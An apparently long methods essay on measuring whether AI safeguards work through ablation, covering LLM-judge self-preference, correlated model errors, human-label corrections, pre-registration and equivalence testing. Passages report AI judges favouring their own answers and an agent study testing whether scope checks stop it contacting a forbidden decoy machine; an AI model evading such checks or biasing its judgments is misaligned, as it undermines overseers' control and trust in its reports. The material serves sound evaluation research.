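*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks on which one answer was objectively better, and found that much of capable models' preference for their own answers was legitimate because those answers were often better. The harmful preference occurred mostly when the judge's own answer was wrong. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were, they were more biased toward their own answer. Having the judge reason at length before judging reduced the harmful preference.

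Researchers can easily overestimate even that part. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it, and a simple test would count that choice as self-preference if the answer was the judge's own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared judges with a corrected baseline. On one set of math problems, the measured self-preference of Qwen 2.5 32B fell from 46.6% to 8.3%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B disappeared.

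For an ablation, the size of a judge's preference for its own family's text matters less than whether that preference differs between the arms. If the same model wrote every output, a judge from that model's family may be too lenient in both arms, which weakens the measured effect but probably won't reverse it. The risk is greater when the safeguard changes which model wrote the text. Suppose another developer's model rewrites doubtful drafts in the email pipeline. A judge from the generator's family might prefer the unrewritten drafts and understate the benefit, while a judge from the rewriter's family might overstate it. A judge from a third family avoids both problems, but not the errors that models from different families share.

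### Errors that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 71 models, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company picked the same wrong answer more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

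Some of these shared "errors" may come from faulty questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer, and attributes such agreement to a flawed test. Seven questions out of more than 12,000 are too few to explain averages like those of Kim and colleagues, but wrong answer keys will inflate any measure of shared errors.

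Kim and colleagues then used models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge therefore marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had given the same answer. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Both errors could affect the same ablation. If a safeguard raises a pipeline's accuracy from below the judge's to above it, the judge overrates the pipeline without the safeguard and underrates the pipeline with it, so the safeguard looks less useful than it is.

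### Why agreement among judges proves less than it seems to

Many investigators use several judges and count their votes. As with layered safeguards, the value of the extra judges depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, and half of the replies they read are bad. If all three call a reply bad, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 if their errors are independent, but 4 to 1 if they always make the same errors.

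Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. A common summary is the effective number of votes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, barely higher than its best member's 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of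 combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings. But the result was similar when the same panel chose the better of two responses. It was right 93% of the time and was still worth only 2.0 votes.

It is less clear whether judges from different developers are more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, found that errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found almost no such difference among the most capable models. On 400 response pairs, the average correlation was 0.42 between such models from different developers and 0.40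 among three Gemini models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

The top models shared few errors with small open models (error correlation of 0.07), and combining the two groups raised the effective number of votes to 3.8. The most accurate panel was still the three strong models from different developers, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. The effective number of votes measures repetition within a panel and isn't enough on its own for choosing judges.

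Treating several judges' votes on one output as independent observations is another form of pseudoreplication. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs, each scored by ten judges, and tested whether the judges preferred one group of responses. The result was significant in 79% of the sets when the test treated every vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when it counted each response pair once. The gap was this large for only one type of task; for math, it was 2 points or less.

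### Cross-model review of the finished analysis

Some researchers also have a model check the analysis and write-up after scoring. In Dong's November 2026 study of automated auditing, Claude designed, ran and wrote up the experiments under Dong's direction, and GPT-6 Astra then reviewed each report. Astra had access to the raw records and was instructed to rerun the analysis and check every sentence against them. The reports needed between 3 and 21 rounds of review before Astra approved them.

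The reviews changed several figures:

- A program had loaded the wrong set of readings for one family of models and an incomplete set for another. Dong recomputed every comparison between model families in that report.
- A study of clarified specifications had wrongly excluded one program. Its main result changed from 9 of 31 to 9 of 32, and the estimated effect from 29.0 to 28.1 points.
- A report gave the number of changed labels as 71 when the data showed 67.
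- Two methods for calculating 95% intervals turned out to contain the true value only 42% and 8% of the time. Dong stopped using both.

Dong found the reviewers reliable at recomputing numbers but not at judging what the numbers meant. Most rejections concerned claims in the text, and many concerned sentences Claude had added in response to objections from an earlier round. In every case, the reviewers raised substantive objections in the round just before approval. Approval therefore shows only that they found nothing serious in the last round, and Dong describes the process as a filter of unknown recall.

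Dong writes that such review leaves in place the errors that look right to a language model. The study on specifications had used 384 readings to audit the wrong program. Automated checks correctly confirmed that the code was identical in every condition, but every condition contained the same wrong program. Astra also missed the mistake. Claude eventually found it while reading a rating sheet, where a program returned the output that its tests had supposedly rejected. Since a language model did find the error, what a reviewer reads may matter as much as which model does the reviewing.

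Astra's independence was also limited. It had helped decide which findings counted as successes in the study on specifications before reviewing that study, and no human rated anything. Every review prompt also stated the result Astra was supposed to check. Dong once tried to withhold it, but the files supplied to Astra still contained it. That review produced six new objections, including the miscounted labels, even though the report had already been through six rounds. There was no seventh ordinary round for comparison, so the effect of the changed prompt is unknown.

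### Making the scores more trustworthy

The simplest precaution is to hide which arm each output came from and score the outputs in random order. This prevents a judge from acting on the label, but the text can still reveal the arm, for example when only one arm's replies cite documents. Hiding which model wrote an output has the same weakness. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that the preference returned when they removed stylistic differences more thoroughly.

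The judge should also receive all the evidence it needs, in the same form for every arm. Counting "cannot tell" verdicts by arm is an easy way to find missing evidence, and would have exposed the fault in Dong's rating sheet. Even with complete evidence, a judge may overlook some of it, and the extra material can reveal which arm it is scoring.

Using judges from several families is worthwhile if the investigator reports the estimated effect separately for each judge. If one judge finds a reduction of 10 points and another finds none, a combined score would hide how much the result depends on the judge. Even judges that agree may share an error. The judges also have to be separate in practice. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed models, repeated its analysis with a second classifier's labels. But the main analysis had already used that classifier whenever a content filter blocked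 the first judge, so the two sets of labels partly overlapped.

None of these steps measures how often the judge is wrong in each arm. For that, people have to score a sample of outputs. One way to use their labels is to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and then correct its readings. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in the notation above is

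$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, this correction turns the readings of 24% and 17% back into 20% and 10%. But the investigator needs to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each arm. If the judge's reading is 18% in both arms because its sensitivity differs between them, applying 0.8 and 0.9 to both gives 11.4% twice, which still hides the effect. In Fiedler's biology test, correcting both models' scores with the same values produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction.

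The formula also fails when the judge misses too many defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with a recall of about 0.2 that reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23, and the corrected estimate was zero or less. Even with a good judge, small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Crayton corrected one comparison using 48 responses per arm, which were also labeled by a model, and the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points. Takano's hiring study checked the judge on only 20 resumes in total, far too few to compare the judge's accuracy between conditions.

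The sample has to include outputs that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), an LLM labeled job advertisements as remote or not. A check of its precision raised no concern, but the model had missed many of the better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. Auditing advertisements from both the remote and non-remote groups, without showing the auditor the model's labels, corrected the estimate.

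The same approach works for an ablation, and it doesn't require an estimate of the judge's sensitivity. Suppose each arm in the first example has 1,000 replies. A person reads 100 that the judge flagged and 100 that it passed from each arm, or 400 in total. In each arm, the estimated bad rate is

$$\hat{p} = q\,b_{\text{flagged}} + (1-q)\,b_{\text{passed}}$$

where $q$ is the share of replies the judge flagged and each $b$ is the share of that group's sample that the person called bad. This would estimate the 10-point effect to within about 5 points either way, even if the judge were much less accurate in one arm. Reading 200 random replies from each arm and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 7 points. The judge therefore saves some human work, but less than an investigator might hope. The estimate also inherits any mistakes the person makes, so the person shouldn't know the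 arm either.

An investigator who can't get human labels can at least calculate how much the judge's accuracy would have to differ between arms to produce the result on its own. In the earlier example, the readings were 24% without the safeguard and 17% with it. If the safeguard did nothing and 20% of replies were bad in both arms, a judge with a specificity of 0.9 would have to catch 80% of the bad replies without the safeguard and only 45% with it. That seems unlikely if the safeguard only blocks bad replies at random, but quite possible if it rewrites them. In Crayton's experiment, changing 7 of 600 labels would have been enough to erase the 2.3-point difference.

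## What pre-registration fixes and what it leaves open

The result of an ablation can depend on small choices, such as whether to count runs or pairs in Takano's hiring study, or what to put in place of the broken classifier's verdicts in the gateway. An investigator who makes these choices after seeing the results can end up choosing the most flattering result, perhaps without noticing.

To pre-register a study, the investigator makes a dated, fixed record of its hypotheses, measures and analyses before knowing the results, usually in a public registry such as the Open Science Framework. Readers can then check that the results didn't influence these choices, though the choices may still be poor ones.

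### What to fix in advance

Suppose the email company wants to know whether it can drop the verifier. Its registration might contain these entries:

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| The safeguard and what removing it means | The verifier with its current model and prompt. "Off" means that every draft it would have read goes to the next step |
| Unit of analysis | One customer email, averaging the scores if it has several drafts |
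| Exclusions | Emails that the generator still can't answer after one retry, in either arm |
| Judge | Exact model version, prompt and evidence, the same for both arms, plus a human check of 200 replies per arm |
| Main measure | Bad replies sent, as a share of all emails |
| Test | One-sided test at the 5% level |
| Smallest effect that matters | 2 more bad replies per 100 emails |
| Testing several safeguards | Holm correction across the filter, the verifier and the employee |

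Exclusions need particular care because a safeguard can cause them. If the verifier makes some runs time out and the investigator drops those runs, the comparison leaves out part of the verifier's effect.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives a template for experiments that use LLMs. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.) The template asks for the full prompts and settings, a definition of a valid output, a rule for handling invalid outputs (such as one rerun followed by exclusion), and the share of invalid outputs above which the researcher will abandon a model.

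The last row of the table matters because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. If a company tests five useless safeguards at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks effective is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. The Holm correction compensates by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The registration has to list every test, because an investigator who ran ten and reports three could otherwise correct for only three.

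### Recorded runs that someone has already seen

Retrospective ablation uses an existing log, and the analyst may have watched the system run for months. This undermines pre-registration, which works best when nobody could have seen the data. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* (Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues, 2022) concludes that pre-registration can't fully protect against bias once researchers have had access to the data.

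When the data already exist, how much protection pre-registration still gives depends on what the researchers know about them. *Preregistration of secondary data analysis* (van den Akker, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) provides a 25-question template for such analyses. It advises researchers who already know the result of a test to drop the confirmatory analysis or use other data. Researchers with only indirect knowledge can still run a confirmatory test, but they should disclose what they know.

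In the filter-and-verifier example, the log already shows that the verifier caught 20 bad drafts, so registering a prediction about that number would be pointless. But the filter blocked 60 drafts, and nobody knows how many of those the verifier would have caught. The company can still register a prediction about that number before running the verifier on them. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) similarly says that registration is typically fine for language-processing studies when the test data exist but the system's outputs and scores don't. In many replays, the outputs exist and only the scores are missing, so the investigator should at least register before anyone scores them.

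Several other precautions help:

- **Put a hash of the log in the registration.** A later reader can then confirm that nobody added or removed runs. The hash doesn't show who had read the log, so van den Akker and colleagues' template also asks when each author first downloaded and opened the data. Baldwin and colleagues suggest an electronic checkout system that records this automatically.
- **Hold back some of the runs.** The analyst explores one part of the log, registers a plan and then tests it on the rest. Baldwin and colleagues mention using about 35% of the data for exploration and want someone independent to make the split. Repeated runs of one case should stay on the same side, or the analyst will have seen near copies of the test data.
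- **Hide the answer while planning.** Someone else can shuffle the scores or relabel the arms, so that the analyst can check the code and the amount of missing data without seeing the effect. Relabeling may not work for an ablation if one arm obviously lacks the verifier's rejections.
- **Register a decision tree.** For example, if the judge answers "cannot tell" much more often in one arm, the plan might require people to score those outputs.

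Holding back runs reduces the sample for the final test. The held-back runs also come from the same system and period as the others, so they can't show whether the result will hold in later periods.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes a similar two-phase registration, in which researchers complete the second phase after developing a model but before opening the test data. In a trial of the procedure, one participant noticed only in the second phase that they had forgotten to set a random seed, and wanted to register the change. Some participants also said it might be hard in practice to tell whether anyone had already accessed the test data.

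*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that, instead of committing to a prior plan, researchers can show how their results change under other reasonable analyses. For researchers who have already seen the data, Baldwin and colleagues recommend a form of this called multiverse analysis, which reports the results of every defensible combination of choices. Thomas and colleagues object that researchers can still select which alternatives to run and report. Registering the list of alternatives would largely answer that objection.

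### Registering before the next model exists

The surest remedy is to repeat the test on data that didn't exist when the investigator registered the plan. Thomas and colleagues propose doing this with new models. A researcher tunes the procedure on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then runs it on the first eligible model released.

The researchers tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, where the answer should be none. The second was how often the later of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the answer was about half the time. They used 11 configurations, which differed in prompt wording, settings and whether the model judged items one at a time or in batches. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labeled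 at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues ran these configurations on 14 existing models and registered the protocol on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20. Five more models followed, and across all 20, hacks did not carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

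These rates are less impressive given how often any configuration produced a false finding. By a count of the published results, 44 of 184 usable diary results (24%) crossed the threshold. Configurations that crossed it on one model crossed it again on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%). So a successful hack was hardly more likely than any other configuration to succeed on the next model, as one would expect if most of the hacks were luck. The threshold was low enough to cross by luck, since 100 coin tosses give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. Only 2 of the 184 results reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues equate with significance at 5%.

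The reviews give better evidence that some hacks reflect real biases. In the reviews, 12% of all results crossed the threshold, compared with 26% of those that followed a success on the previous model. The protocol therefore seems good at stopping researchers from exploiting luck, but a prompt that misleads many models in the same way could still pass.

The protocol didn't make real effects harder to find. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create true differences, measurements with the next model detected them about as often as second measurements with the same model. The wait between registration and the next release is also short, with a median of about 10 days.

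For an ablation, this approach suits the judge better than the rest of the pipeline. The company could keep the outputs and the judge's prompt fixed and have the next eligible model score the outputs. If it also replaced the generator, a different result might only mean that the safeguard works differently with the new model. The written instructions, for example, protected DeepSeek's model but not Qwen's.

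### "No significant difference" is not "no effect"

A company that hopes to drop the verifier can't use an ordinary significance test to show that little will change. Suppose that 10% of 200 replies are bad with the verifier and 12% of another 200 are bad without it. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 8 points, so the data are compatible with 8 more bad replies per 100. A smaller study would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so a team could make any safeguard look useless by running too few tests.

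An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The investigator sets a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would not matter, and then has to rule out anything bigger. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). With an estimated difference $\hat d$ and a standard error $s$, both tests succeed at the 5% level if

$$-\Delta < \hat d - 1.645\,s \quad\text{and}\quad \hat d + 1.645\,s < \Delta$$

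To show that two arms are equivalent, the whole 90% interval for the difference between them has to lie within the margin. If 10% of replies are bad in both arms and the margin is 2 points, about 3,900 replies per arm give an 80% chance of success. A company that only needs to rule out an increase in bad replies can use one of the two one-sided tests, which takes about 2,800 per arm. The registration has to state the margin, because an investigator who has seen the interval can always choose a margin that contains it.

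*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) pre-registered a margin of 2 points for a study of scaffolds, the software that organizes a model's calls. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, either directly or through one of three scaffolds. ReAct, a simple agent, alternated between reasoning and acting with a few basic tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticized the answer, and the first could revise it once. Map-reduce split each question into parts, had separate calls answer them and combined the results. The analysis covered 60,112 responses.

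A program scored most questions by comparing a multiple-choice answer with the key. An LLM judge scored the other 19% after Gringras's software had removed traces of the scaffold and the model's identity. Replacing the judge with a keyword rule for detecting refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

| Scaffold, compared with a direct call | Change in safe answers, in points | 95% interval | Equivalent within 2 points? |
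|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 | Yes |
| Multi-agent with critic | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 | Yes |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 | No |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold had statistically significant effects, but both were too small to matter by the registered standard. With so many responses, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

The critic is the closest thing to a safeguard in this study. Its pooled effect is almost zero, which is misleading because the critic helped with one kind of question and did considerable harm with another. It raised the share of correct answers on a test of common misconceptions from 83.5% to 87.6%, but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage gave the answer. When Gringras tested each scaffold on each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons met the equivalence standard.

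The critic's result also depended on how the data were analysed. Its registered main estimate was a small fall in safety. Exploratory work on five of the models tried 384 alternative analyses, and 74% of them showed a significant improvement. Map-reduce lowered safety significantly in all 18 analyses of a smaller set.

### How the question format mattered more

Gringras traced part of the map-reduce result to how the scaffold split up questions. The scaffold usually left the answer options out of the parts it sent to separate calls. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for a fifth model.

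This led to another experiment, in which five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the share of safe answers by 4.8 points on bias, 5.7 on common misconceptions and 19.6 on sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 9.2 points. These differences are much larger than the average effects of ReAct and the critic. Within each format, a scaffold that gave every call the whole question barely changed the overall score. The scoring method may account for some of the difference between formats, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an LLM scored the open-ended ones.

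Removing a safeguard in an ablation can also change the format in which the model receives its task or the judge receives the model's answer. A registered margin of 2 points is of little use if an unnoticed format change can move the score by 5 or 20 points.

### An approval step that worked without improving the results

*Admitted Is Not Effective* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2026) pre-registers a test of a pipeline that fixes software problems. LLM agents plan a change, write it, review it and respond to the review. After every ten changes, another agent uses the review comments to propose new rules for the pipeline. An approval step called the Notary then checks whether the evidence for each rule exists and supports the rule.

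The Notary worked as intended, admitting 55 of 89 proposed rules and rejecting 34, including 8 that cited nonexistent comments. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues then compared the original rules with the final ones on problems that the pipeline hadn't learned from, with 240 runs for each set of rules. Review comments fell from 114 to 100, but two sets of runs with identical prompts had differed by 15 comments. The number of problems solved, as judged by hidden tests, went from 62 to 56 (p = .21).

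The number of rejected rules, like Moutesidis's count of suppressed findings, shows that the approval step was active but not whether it helped. The experiment also can't show what the Notary contributed, because no arm used the proposed rules without its approval. If most of the rejected rules were harmful, the Notary may have prevented a decline.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues report no measurable change, but they don't claim there was no effect. If the runs are independent, the hidden-test results imply a 95% interval of about −6 to +1 points for the change in the share of problems solved. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but some harm is possible. The test was also unlikely to detect a change, because 103 of the 120 problems had the same outcome in all four runs.

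The registered plan used an estimate of about 6 review comments per change, based on an earlier study with four reviewers. The new pipeline had one stricter reviewer and smaller changes, and it produced 0.45 comments per change. A small pilot of the actual pipeline would probably have revealed the lower rate before registration.

Registration did help guard against overinterpreting one result. The planning agent got stuck in 52 runs with the final rules, compared with 71 before (p = .03). Gullstrand Heander and colleagues labeled this comparison exploratory because they added it after setting the plan, and a Holm correction for ten comparisons raised the p-value to .27.

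### What registration leaves open

A registered measure can still test the wrong thing. Gringras originally registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, then realized that the questions tested factual knowledge about AI, such as whether a model uses a self-attention mechanism. Gringras registered new questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a control.

Amendments like this are often sensible, but readers need to see them. Gringras lists nine points at which the study departed from the plan or at first appeared to, including an added model, a different statistical model and a wrongly set limit on response length. By contrast, Baldwin and colleagues cite a check of 23 registered psychology articles that all deviated from their plans, though only one disclosed it. They also cite evidence that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if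 registration reduces selective reporting. But in *Preregistration in practice* (2024), van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared registered and unregistered psychology studies and found no robust evidence that registration prevents p-hacking.

Results can also change between versions of a paper. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of Gringras's study, gives the format gap for bias as 16.2 points, while the paper gives it as 4.8. The earlier account also calls the format experiment confirmatory, whereas the paper calls it exploratory with a design frozen in advance.

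Investigators also can't freeze models that run on a company's servers. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy responses because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered instead of Gemini 3 Pro, which left no Gemini results for that benchmark. A registration can name an exact version and require the software to check which model answered each request. Running the arms in mixed order also helps, since an unannounced change will then affect both.

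Rare events are harder to deal with. In Moutesidis's registered studies, the agent never contacted the decoy machine in 60 runs. If a contact has probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{60}$. The highest rate compatible with that result at one-sided 95% confidence is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

The agent could still contact a forbidden machine in up to about one run in 20. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a contact, and more if the runs tend to have similar outcomes.

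Comparing runs with and without the scope checks is no easier. If removing the checks raised the true contact rate from zero to 1%, there would still be a 55% chance of seeing no contact in 60 runs without them. An investigator can produce more contacts by placing the agent in situations where it is more likely to leave its permitted area. These tests can show whether the checks work when needed, but estimating how many contacts the checks prevent in ordinary use also requires knowing how often such situations arise.
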